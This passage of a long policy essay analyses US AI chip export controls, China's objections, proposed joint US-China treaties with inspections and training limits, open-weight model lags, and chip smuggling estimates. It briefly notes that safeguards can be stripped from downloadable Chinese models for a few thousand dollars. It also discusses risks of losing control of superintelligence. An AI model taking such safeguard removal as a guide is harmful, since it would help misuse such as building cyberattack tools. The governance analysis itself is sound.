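Other commentators see American restrictions as containment. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to rally allies into a "small circle" against China. He also said that Chinese operators and some computing centres had almost entirely switched to domestic chips. That claim is hard to reconcile with the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It also weakens the complaint that China is being denied American chips, since a country that no longer needed them would lose little without them.

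Yao could, without contradiction, want a ban on AI systems that copy themselves and think that American chip controls are meant to hold China back. The red lines would forbid everyone from building certain systems, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule restricted who could get the means to build AI. A joint statement by volunteers and an interview in a party newspaper are poor evidence of how many Chinese researchers hold either view.

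### Military use of civilian chips

The United States replies that China's civilian and military sectors are so closely connected that chips sold to one cannot be kept from the other. China has a national policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies, universities and the armed forces share technology and research. BIS has cited the military risk since its 2022 controls. The same chip can run a chatbot or simulate a missile, and American officials cannot inspect the data centre. On this argument, a Chinese buyer's good record offers little assurance, because its government could later demand access to the chips.

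If that is right, it justifies treating Chinese companies as a group, which is what China complains about. It does not justify using a 1989 arms embargo as the test, and it would apply more to some things a Chinese company might do with 1,000 chips than to others.

China's State Council Information Office describes the country's military AI work as defensive, promises to keep weapons under human control and says China will not enter an AI arms race. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute military superiority. Chinese officials regularly answer American security arguments by accusing Washington of stretching the concept of national security. They did so again in October 2026, this time with China as the supplier losing customers, after the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions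 on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue.

China's assurances about its intentions will not persuade anyone who already distrusts them. But the American armed forces also buy commercial AI, so the American argument that military use disqualifies a country from buying chips would also disqualify the United States and most of Tier 1. American officials can answer that no country has to help arm its rival. That is a good reason to refuse a sale, but China has no reason to accept it as a general rule.

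Inspections could show whether civilian buyers were keeping their chips in civilian use, but China's record on inspections is mixed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for every member, China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The State Council Information Office says no other member has received more. On nuclear weapons, where the five recognized powers keep their arsenals, China insists that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most.

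## The case for a jointly run regime, and what it could take from the rule

Export controls can slow a rival's AI development, but they don't protect against a dangerous system that the rival still builds or publishes. Some researchers therefore argue that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, will have to restrict the most dangerous capabilities together. Their proposals differ greatly in how much power China would have, from one that would require it to satisfy a body of American allies before buying chips to one that would let it veto training runs in the United States.

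### Why one country's restraint may not be enough

The most sweeping argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. They think that nobody yet knows how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction, whichever country built it.

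They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates may be too short, because a company that is six months behind while copying the leader's methods may need longer once the leader stops, though others would still catch up eventually.

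In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang give a reason for cooperation that does not depend on the risk of human extinction. They argue that all governments want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. If a company published the weights of a model as skilled as an expert virologist, nobody could take them back. They think this could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing the same model, because terrorists are far more likely to make a bioweapon. The US government can forbid American companies from publishing such a model, but it needs the Chinese government to stop Chinese companies.

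The case for a joint regime depends on which danger Washington fears most. If it is China's armed forces using AI against the United States, sharing control with China offers little and denying China chips makes sense. The case is stronger if Washington mainly fears terrorists or a system that nobody controls, because a model built in China is then as dangerous as one built in the United States.

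Even a shared fear might not produce restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They add that without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of secretly continuing and would continue too.

### Applicant, rival or co-author

In Belfield's "Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI", China would be an applicant. His Secure Chips Agreement would need only five governments to participate actively (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), because their companies dominate the supply chain. They would start by giving each top chip a unique identity and recording its movements in a registry, which he thinks could begin with reports from six companies. Later they would require security features on the chips, and eventually they would withhold large quantities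 of chips from any state whose AI regulation an international agency had not certified. He doubts that states could get around this by stockpiling, since new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

Belfield considered including China in the agency, which could stop the leading countries from undercutting each other on safety. But he thought the agency was more likely to consist of American allies, given the hostility between the US and Chinese governments, China's objections to chip controls and the fear of Chinese spying. China could still earn looser controls if the members could verify its assurances, which Belfield points out is more than the existing controls offer.

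Belfield does not explain why China would trust a verdict from an agency made up of its rival's allies. He also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train the largest models. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to that partnership, so China could pass certification and still be unable to buy them, which makes the offer even less attractive. Belfield mentions a more equal arrangement only as a possible further institution, a "new START for AI", named after the nuclear treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

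Hendrycks and colleagues see China as a rival that the United States must deter, but also as a government with its own chips to guard. They expect each power to sabotage any project that might give the other dominance, or that the other might fail to control. Sabotage could begin with spying and secret tampering and escalate to open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation. It would not require a treaty, although inspections could help each side tell a threatening project from an ordinary consumer service.

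They reserve nonproliferation for terrorists and "small pariah states". An agency such as BIS would license sales of advanced chips, and sellers would identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Inspectors and tamper-evident cameras would check that the chips stayed where they should. Officials would also verify the disposal of chips declared broken, so that nobody could resell them.

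China would not help run this system. The paper suggests that the United States could encourage China to treat its advanced chips like fissile material by doing the same with its own. It cites as a precedent the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The comparison is weak, because Russia needed money and technical help, while China mainly wants chips. The paper does not explain what China would get in return for cooperating. Its own example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that secretly sends its chips to China, so the proposal asks China to guard against smugglers who supply Chinese buyers. The paper also does not explain who would decide which states are pariahs. Washington and Beijing could probably agree about a terrorist group, but might not about Iran.

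Only Scher and colleagues propose that China help write the rules. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would count chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

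The limits would apply to the United States and China as well as everyone else. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times the proposed limit to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the training in writing.

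Members would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would otherwise undermine the ban. If the computing needed for a given level of ability fell threefold a year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the ban in a little over four years:

3⁴·² ≈ 100

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was willing to sign such a treaty in 2025. They sketch a gradual route in which the two countries would start with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. The countries would negotiate limits only after these steps. Scher and colleagues expect growing fear of superintelligence to provide the political will, but they do not explain what would happen if only one government became afraid.

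Equal rules would also affect the two countries' unequal chip industries differently. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could buy chips that the United States now denies it. The authors accept that the United States would give up its technological lead in AI. Sales of chipmaking equipment, however, would need the consent of both governments, and members would restrict research into better chipmaking. The United States could therefore keep Chinese chip factories behind for as long as the treaty lasted. It is unclear whether Chinese engineers would be allowed to develop even the methods that Taiwanese factories already use.

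### Which clauses two equal governments could share

A simple way to test whether China could write and enforce a clause of the AI Diffusion Rule as an equal is to swap the names of China and the United States in the clause and ask whether Washington would sign the result.

| Clause of the 2025 rule | Could equal custodians share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in TPP | Yes | Anyone who knows a chip's specifications can calculate it, and the answer does not depend on who owns the chip. |
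| Data centre security standards | Yes, with changes | Guards, tamper detection and audits protect chips from any thief. The standards would have to apply to American and Chinese sites too, without the bans on Chinese ties. |
| End-user checks | Yes, with changes | Both governments need to know who will get the chips. Buyers would make their promises to a joint body instead of BIS. |
| Reports and inventories | Yes, with changes | Both governments would have to receive the same information and report on their own chips. |
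| National quotas | Only after renegotiation | A cap can be neutral, but the United States chose these figures alone and set no quota for itself. |
| Controls on closed weights | In part | The two could share a threshold based on training operations, but not a presumption of denial that covers every Chinese company and no American one. |
| Tier 3 defined by the US arms embargo list | No | China is on the list, and only the United States can change it. |
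| Headquarters test | No | It restricts Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate and however they behave. |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips | No | China would have to accept American authority over sales between other countries. |
| Licence review by US agencies alone | No | China would have no part in the decision. |

The rule's method of counting chips is the easiest part to reuse. Scher and colleagues adopt the American formula for total processing performance (TPP) and use the H100 as their standard chip. They would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP. That is a thousandth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule required sellers to send BIS a Tier 1 buyer's certification, so the same unit can serve a much stricter regime. Because TPP ignores memory, they would also monitor any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. The two governments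 would still need a way to test each other's chips, since either could understate the performance of its own.

The American rules already contained a reporting form that a joint regime could use. According to the regulatory text in AGORA, a seller notifying BIS of a shipment of less sensitive chips to China had to give each chip's TPP, performance density and memory bandwidth. It also had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster, how powerful the finished cluster would be and whether outside customers would use it. If the United States and China ran a regime together, they would want the same facts about any large data centre. For chip factories using the manufacturing exception, sellers had to count the chips going in and out and update their records at least every six months. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their registers of large clusters every 90 days.

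The security standards would need more rewriting than they appear to. They ban unescorted access for anyone who has worked for the Chinese government. A joint regime could not keep that ban, because it would cover inspectors from Beijing. Washington would not accept a matching ban on former American officials. The two countries could instead vet inspectors individually, or require inspectors from both countries to enter together.

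*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar tools for an international pause on large training runs, including a chip registry, chain-of-custody records and checks on customers. Most of its list comes from earlier work by MIRI researchers, so the two proposals do not independently support each other. The list also includes export controls and production quotas, which one country can impose alone or several can run together. Whether China was an equal would depend on who set the terms and who could enforce them.

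A joint regime would need to replace the four clauses that fail the test. Scher and colleagues would replace the embargo list and the headquarters test with membership. Members could buy chips under a presumption of approval, while non-members would face a presumption of denial. This is still a hierarchy, but a government could leave the bottom group by joining and accepting inspections, an option China did not have under the US arms embargo.

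Replacing American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips is harder. Under a treaty, each government would normally control the factories on its own territory, but Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China might object to a similar arrangement for chips that gave Washington a special role in Taiwan.

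### A 100,000-chip data centre in India

Suppose an Indian cloud company wants to put 100,000 H100s in a data centre near Mumbai. At 15,824 TPP each, the chips total about 1.58 billion TPP, which would have used up India's quota under the 2025 rule even if BIS had doubled it. The company would therefore have applied to become a national validated end user, and the rising ceiling for such companies would have let it finish the project by 2027.

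BIS would have decided whether to approve the company, and the Indian government would have needed an arrangement with Washington. An accredited assessor would have checked the site's security every year, and BIS could have inspected its records. China would have had no say, and the company would have had to stop relying on Chinese AI chips. The company could have lost its legal right to the chips over a disagreement between Washington and Delhi, but not over one between Washington and Beijing, although Beijing could have protested or retaliated.

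Now suppose India belongs to a joint regime with the procedures that Scher and colleagues propose. The company's data centre would be 6,250 times the size at which monitoring begins. The seller's and buyer's governments would notify the technical body at least 14 days before the chips moved. The transfer would need the body's approval, with a presumption in favour of granting it, and the body's inspectors could watch the delivery. Either the United States or China could veto the decision.

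Once the chips were running, the technical body would coordinate continuous monitoring at the site. It could use inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use, and rerun some of the company's declared work to check the declarations. It could also require slow connections between the chips, because training a model takes much more communication between chips than running a finished one. Washington and Beijing would both receive everything the body learned.

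The company could run existing AI models for its customers, but it could do very little training. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s together perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second:

10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250 seconds

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds

Any training run that used the whole data centre for more than about four minutes would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. After about seven hours, the run would reach the limit at which training is banned. The same chips would take about a month to reach the 2025 rule's threshold for controlling model weights. A joint regime with less ambitious aims could use the same procedures with higher limits, which would give the company more freedom to train models.

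### When Washington and Beijing disagree

China might not want India to have 100,000 advanced chips, since the two countries have a disputed border. Under the procedures Scher and colleagues propose, China could block the shipment by vetoing the technical body's approval. The company buying the chips would have needed permission from one foreign government in 2025, but would effectively need it from two under the joint regime.

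A dispute over an inspection would have the opposite result. Suppose Chinese intelligence later suspected that the company had moved 5,000 of its chips to an undeclared building. China could request a "challenge inspection", which would require India to open the building within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States could protect India by refusing. The United States could also block an inspection of a suspected site in Nevada, and China could block one in Sichuan.

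If the two governments disagreed, the consensus rule would thus stop inspections as well as sales, which is a serious weakness in a regime meant to catch secret projects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections, has a better default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council's members vote to stop it. In a council of two, the equivalent would be to inspect unless both governments objected. Each would then have to accept inspections on its own territory at the other's request. The proposed limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would give some protection against harassment.

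If China could not get its inspection, it could demand an explanation from India, which would have to reply within five days. The Council could then rule that India had broken the agreement, but only if the United States agreed. After that, China could act alone. Scher and colleagues would allow any member with credible evidence of a violation aimed at superintelligence to take "protective actions", which could include cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the country that had acted could block a finding against itself.

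A deadlock could therefore return the two powers to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The treaty would still help, because both governments would know more about each other's chips and would have agreed which projects were forbidden. It would also require members not to treat a proper protective action as aggression. But it is hard to believe that India would keep that promise after a Chinese strike near Mumbai, or that the United States would after one in Nevada.

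Technology could let the custodians enforce the rules less violently, but it would make their disagreements more disruptive. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission, and "killswitches" that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. If the Indian company's chips needed permission from both, either government could let its permission lapse and disable a data centre that Indian banks and hospitals relied on.

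### Why other countries might accept two custodians

Tier 2 governments resented restrictions that Washington had written without them, and they could resent an agreement between Washington and Beijing just as much. Such an agreement would also leave them worse off in one respect, because they would have no alternative supplier. In 2025, a country that disliked the American conditions could at least hope to buy Chinese chips once China had enough to export.

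Other countries would also have little power under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. They could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. Any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would take effect without anyone else's consent. By contrast, an amendment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needs a majority of all members and binds only those that ratify it. Other governments could attend a review conference every three years, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions.

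Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint about his more limited agreement as they make about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, as states that might object. If China helped refuse chips to developing countries, they could also cite its own UN resolutions on peaceful uses against it.

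Supporters of joint control can reply that the custodians, unlike the five recognised nuclear powers, would accept the main restriction themselves. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, no country could build superintelligence, and the training limits would restrict the United States and China the most because they have the leading AI companies.

The regime would also benefit its members, who could buy chips under a presumption of approval and keep running existing AI models. The technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China would pay the regular budget. Belfield suggests that developing countries might bargain for more benefits, as they have in biodiversity agreements, where they provide genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits. In AI, they might offer training data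 or cooperation in preventing misuse on their territory. He thinks more research is needed on how much bargaining power they have.

This reply will probably persuade governments with no plans for a large cluster more easily than others. They give up little by accepting training limits, and they may care most about reliable access to AI services. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want large data centres of their own, so they would lose more and would probably demand a share in decisions. They might also doubt that the duties were equal. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites such as military data centres, and they concede that this could make the agreement look unfair.

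The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, which shows that most countries will join an unequal regime if they think it makes them safer. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. The treaty survived those failures. Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so they cannot tolerate even one such failure. They would deny chips to countries that refused to join, impose sanctions where necessary, and use force as a last resort against any that tried to build superintelligence. A country that joined under that pressure would not have been persuaded by shared duties and benefits.

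The Council could offer India a seat, which would answer its complaint about having no say. But under the consensus rule India would also gain a veto, including over inspections in India, and each added member would make deadlock more likely. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so it could respond quickly. As a compromise, a wider group of members could decide on chip sales and the sharing of benefits by majority vote, while the United States and China kept control of the training limits. The Indian company could then get its chips over China's objection, but only if China were willing to join a regime in which other countries could outvote it.

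## Whether the United States can hold the line without China

A joint regime would give China a veto and put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Washington has little reason to accept that if it can limit the spread of AI with its allies alone. Whether it can depends on how far China could replace the model weights and chips that the United States withholds, and the evidence differs between the two.

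### A threshold that a Chinese laboratory could move

The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed weights, 10²⁶ training operations, could rise to the amount of training needed to match the best model with published weights. BIS would judge the match by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that one was exempt. The exemption made sense because refusing a customer closed weights achieves little when equally good ones are free to download.

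Suppose an American company has a closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It needs a licence to send the weights to a bank in São Paulo, and BIS would presume denial. A laboratory in Beijing then publishes the weights of a better model, which would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The American model is now below the threshold, so this control no longer requires a licence to send its weights to the bank, or even to Shanghai, because the exemption depends on the model, not the buyer. If the Beijing laboratory had kept its model closed, the American company would still need a licence to send the weights to either city.

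China's policy on publishing models would thus have helped set the reach of American law, without any decision by BIS.

A Chinese laboratory could also have made the control pointless without moving the threshold, because the exemption depended on training operations rather than ability. If one matched the Beijing model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and published the weights, the threshold would stay at 10²⁶, and the American company would need a licence to export weights that might be no better than a free download. This is realistic, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3% of the threshold.

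The choice of benchmarks would have mattered too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so a threshold tied to widely used benchmarks might have risen faster than the real abilities of open models.

BIS removed the control on model weights in November 2026. A later control, whether imposed by the United States alone or jointly with China, would have the same weakness. It could deny buyers only the advantage that the best closed model has over the best model with published weights.

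### Three months behind

That difference is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on a common index and found the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

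The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap with the best American systems may be larger.

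An average can also hide a smaller gap in the abilities governments worry about most. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP rejected the assumption that China is safely six months behind in hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

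Five months is not much less than six, so the example is weak evidence on whether China is catching up, but it shows how little time withholding a model can gain. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US government licence to receive American goods. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy but does not stop it from publishing a model.

American companies use these models too. The chairmen found Chinese open models "already widely used across the American economy", though much of the use is hard to track. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb has an assistant that runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. It runs on computers in the United States,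 and Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer. Three companies are too few to establish how common the practice is, but they show that firms with easy access to the best American models sometimes prefer Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they do so because the models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

If American companies make that choice, a company in Brazil or Kenya that Washington has refused a closed model will probably make it too.

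### What Chinese restraint would buy

The best American open model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the closed leaders. Chinese releases had shortened that lag by only 84 days. Ergo had been out for just two days, and the difference would have been larger in November. Even so, an agreement that stopped only Chinese companies from publishing their weights would have delayed comparable open models by a few months at most.

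The formal model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* helps explain why. It gives each route to a substitute a constant chance of success per year and adds the chances together. Suppose that a criminal group wants a withheld ability. Chinese releases alone would supply it after four months on average (a rate of 3 a year), American releases after six months (2 a year) and theft after five years (0.2 a year). These rates are only illustrative. With all three routes open:

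average wait = 1 ÷ (3 + 2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.19 years, or 2.3 months

If Chinese companies stop publishing model weights, the wait rises to about five and a half months. If American companies stop as well, it rises to five years. Most of the added delay comes from removing the last easy source of weights, so China's agreement to restrict them would achieve little unless Washington also restrained American developers.

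Washington is leaning toward supporting open-weight models. The House chairmen recommend an American open-weight initiative so that companies have an alternative to Chinese models. That would reduce dependence on China but not the spread of dangerous abilities.

China might also restrict its models for its own reasons. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. It also notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Either change could slow the spread of new models even without a US-China agreement.

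### A twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output

China is much further behind in chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the 8-bit performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

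The United States has other suppliers besides Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's estimated output for the whole year.

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, because China makes little of it. Epoch built its estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

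| Chips Huawei could make in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

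Other estimates mostly agree. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a calculation that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it calculated that China's most advanced chip factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But a die is only the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, and Huawei can't sell the chips without memory. The two views would be closer if Chinese memory production grew quickly.

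Huawei also has to grow quickly just to keep its share of new computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At that rate, Huawei would have to go from 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to 5.5 million in 2028.

There is much less evidence about exports. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but Epoch's figures cover Huawei's production and not where it sells its chips. The Chinese market can probably absorb everything Huawei makes. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, describes Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival, Cambricon, as set to dominate sales in China while Nvidia retreats. Exports would therefore reduce the supply of Huawei chips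 to Chinese developers.

China could still choose to make that sacrifice for a favoured customer. A tenth of Huawei's output in 2026 would equal 88,000 H100s, more than the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a typical Tier 2 country through ordinary licences over three years. That is very small compared with Nvidia's sales, but it would be enough for one government to avoid accepting American conditions.

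### Telling the world not to buy Huawei

BIS tried to limit China's role as a chip supplier on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It issued guidance warning that using three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, could break American law.

BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend chips were designed with American software or made with American equipment, and that Huawei or its suppliers had lacked the necessary US licence. General Prohibition 10, which bars dealing in illegally exported goods, would then apply to later buyers and users. A Malaysian company could be liable for running an Ascend chip in Kuala Lumpur, even if it had no dealings with any American.

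BIS had good grounds for suspicion about at least one of the chips. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies made in Taiwan by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then reworded the press release as a warning about risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law.

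The guidance restricts China as a supplier by deterring its customers. This works on a data centre company that also wants Nvidia chips or does business in dollars. It has little effect on a buyer that the United States has already cut off, and it would have less effect on other customers if Huawei could meet all their needs. American control over Chinese exports therefore depends on the shortage of Chinese chips, which also keeps those exports small.

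### Chips that reach China anyway

Smuggling is the main evidence that US export controls only partly keep AI chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold.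 The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity offers some reassurance, but the assumed detection rate is close to a guess. A rate of 10% would make the total far higher, while at 80% the known cases would account for most of it.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips in just six months of government records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

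These estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a wider count that includes rented Western computing and came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI services perform, came to 2.8 million. The November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to reduce the amount of computing that Chinese companies rent.

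### The case that denial is working

The same numbers support the opposite conclusion. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling would add about 3 percentage points. Smuggling on that scale matters a great deal to China but leaves the American lead intact.

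Smuggling is a sign that advanced chips are scarce in China. Epoch notes that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that if Huawei could offer them something as good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that export controls are causing Huawei to fall further behind, and that the best American chips will go from five times the performance of the best Chinese chips to seventeen times by 2027. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China concluded that the United States and its allies still hold the key chokepoints but have failed to use them fully. On this view, Washington should close the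 gaps in its controls before it considers giving China a share of control.

This is a strong argument about chips, but a country with so little computing power has still produced an open model only three months behind the leaders. The right policy depends on how it did so. The House chairmen emphasise copying. They say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and train their own on it. If copying explains the small gap, American companies could widen it by guarding their services better. If the explanation is smuggled or rented chips, stricter enforcement could widen it. But if Chinese developers have learned to train good models with less computing power, neither measure will help much, and Washington would need China's cooperation to keep dangerous models from spreading.

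The spread of models matters less if Washington mainly fears China's military, because a 25-to-1 lead in new chips may be enough to keep the US military ahead.

### What would settle it

Several measurements could distinguish a line that is holding from one that needs China's help:

| Measurement | Position in 2026 | Evidence for denial | Evidence that China's consent is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
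| Lag of the best Chinese open model | 93 days in December | It grows after limits on renting take full effect in February 2027 | It stays near three months despite fewer foreign chips |
| Lag in dangerous abilities, such as hacking | About five months in one case | Withheld abilities stay out of open models for years | Chinese laboratories keep publishing them within months |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | Huawei's output falls once its foreign stockpile is gone | Output grows faster than 2.5 times a year |
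| Huawei's exports | Exploring foreign markets | Chips stay in China | One foreign customer gets tens of thousands |
| Grey-market price in China | Up to twice the manufacturer's price | The premium rises | The premium disappears |

The price of smuggled chips is a useful measure of how well export controls work because using it doesn't require guessing how many shipments investigators miss. But the premium could fall because smugglers have become more efficient, Huawei's chips have improved or Washington has licensed more sales. The first two would undermine the effort to deny China computing power, while the third would be a result of American policy.

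The lag in open models is the most important of these measurements, and the limits on renting chips offer a rare test of its cause. If Chinese laboratories lose much of their rented computing in 2027 and their next models arrive six or nine months behind instead of three, access to foreign chips was probably a major reason the lag had been so short. The result will be harder to interpret if American developers speed up at the same time, or if officials grant enough licences that the renting continues. The test should also use private benchmarks, since a laboratory short of chips has more reason to tune its models to the public ones.

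## Whether chip denial must end before China can be a partner

People who think the United States needs China's help to limit dangerous AI still disagree about what has to happen first. Washington refuses to sell China its best AI chips and reviews sales of less powerful ones, such as the H200, case by case. Four arguments about whether it can go on doing so lead to different answers:

| Argument | What it implies about denial | What has to be true |
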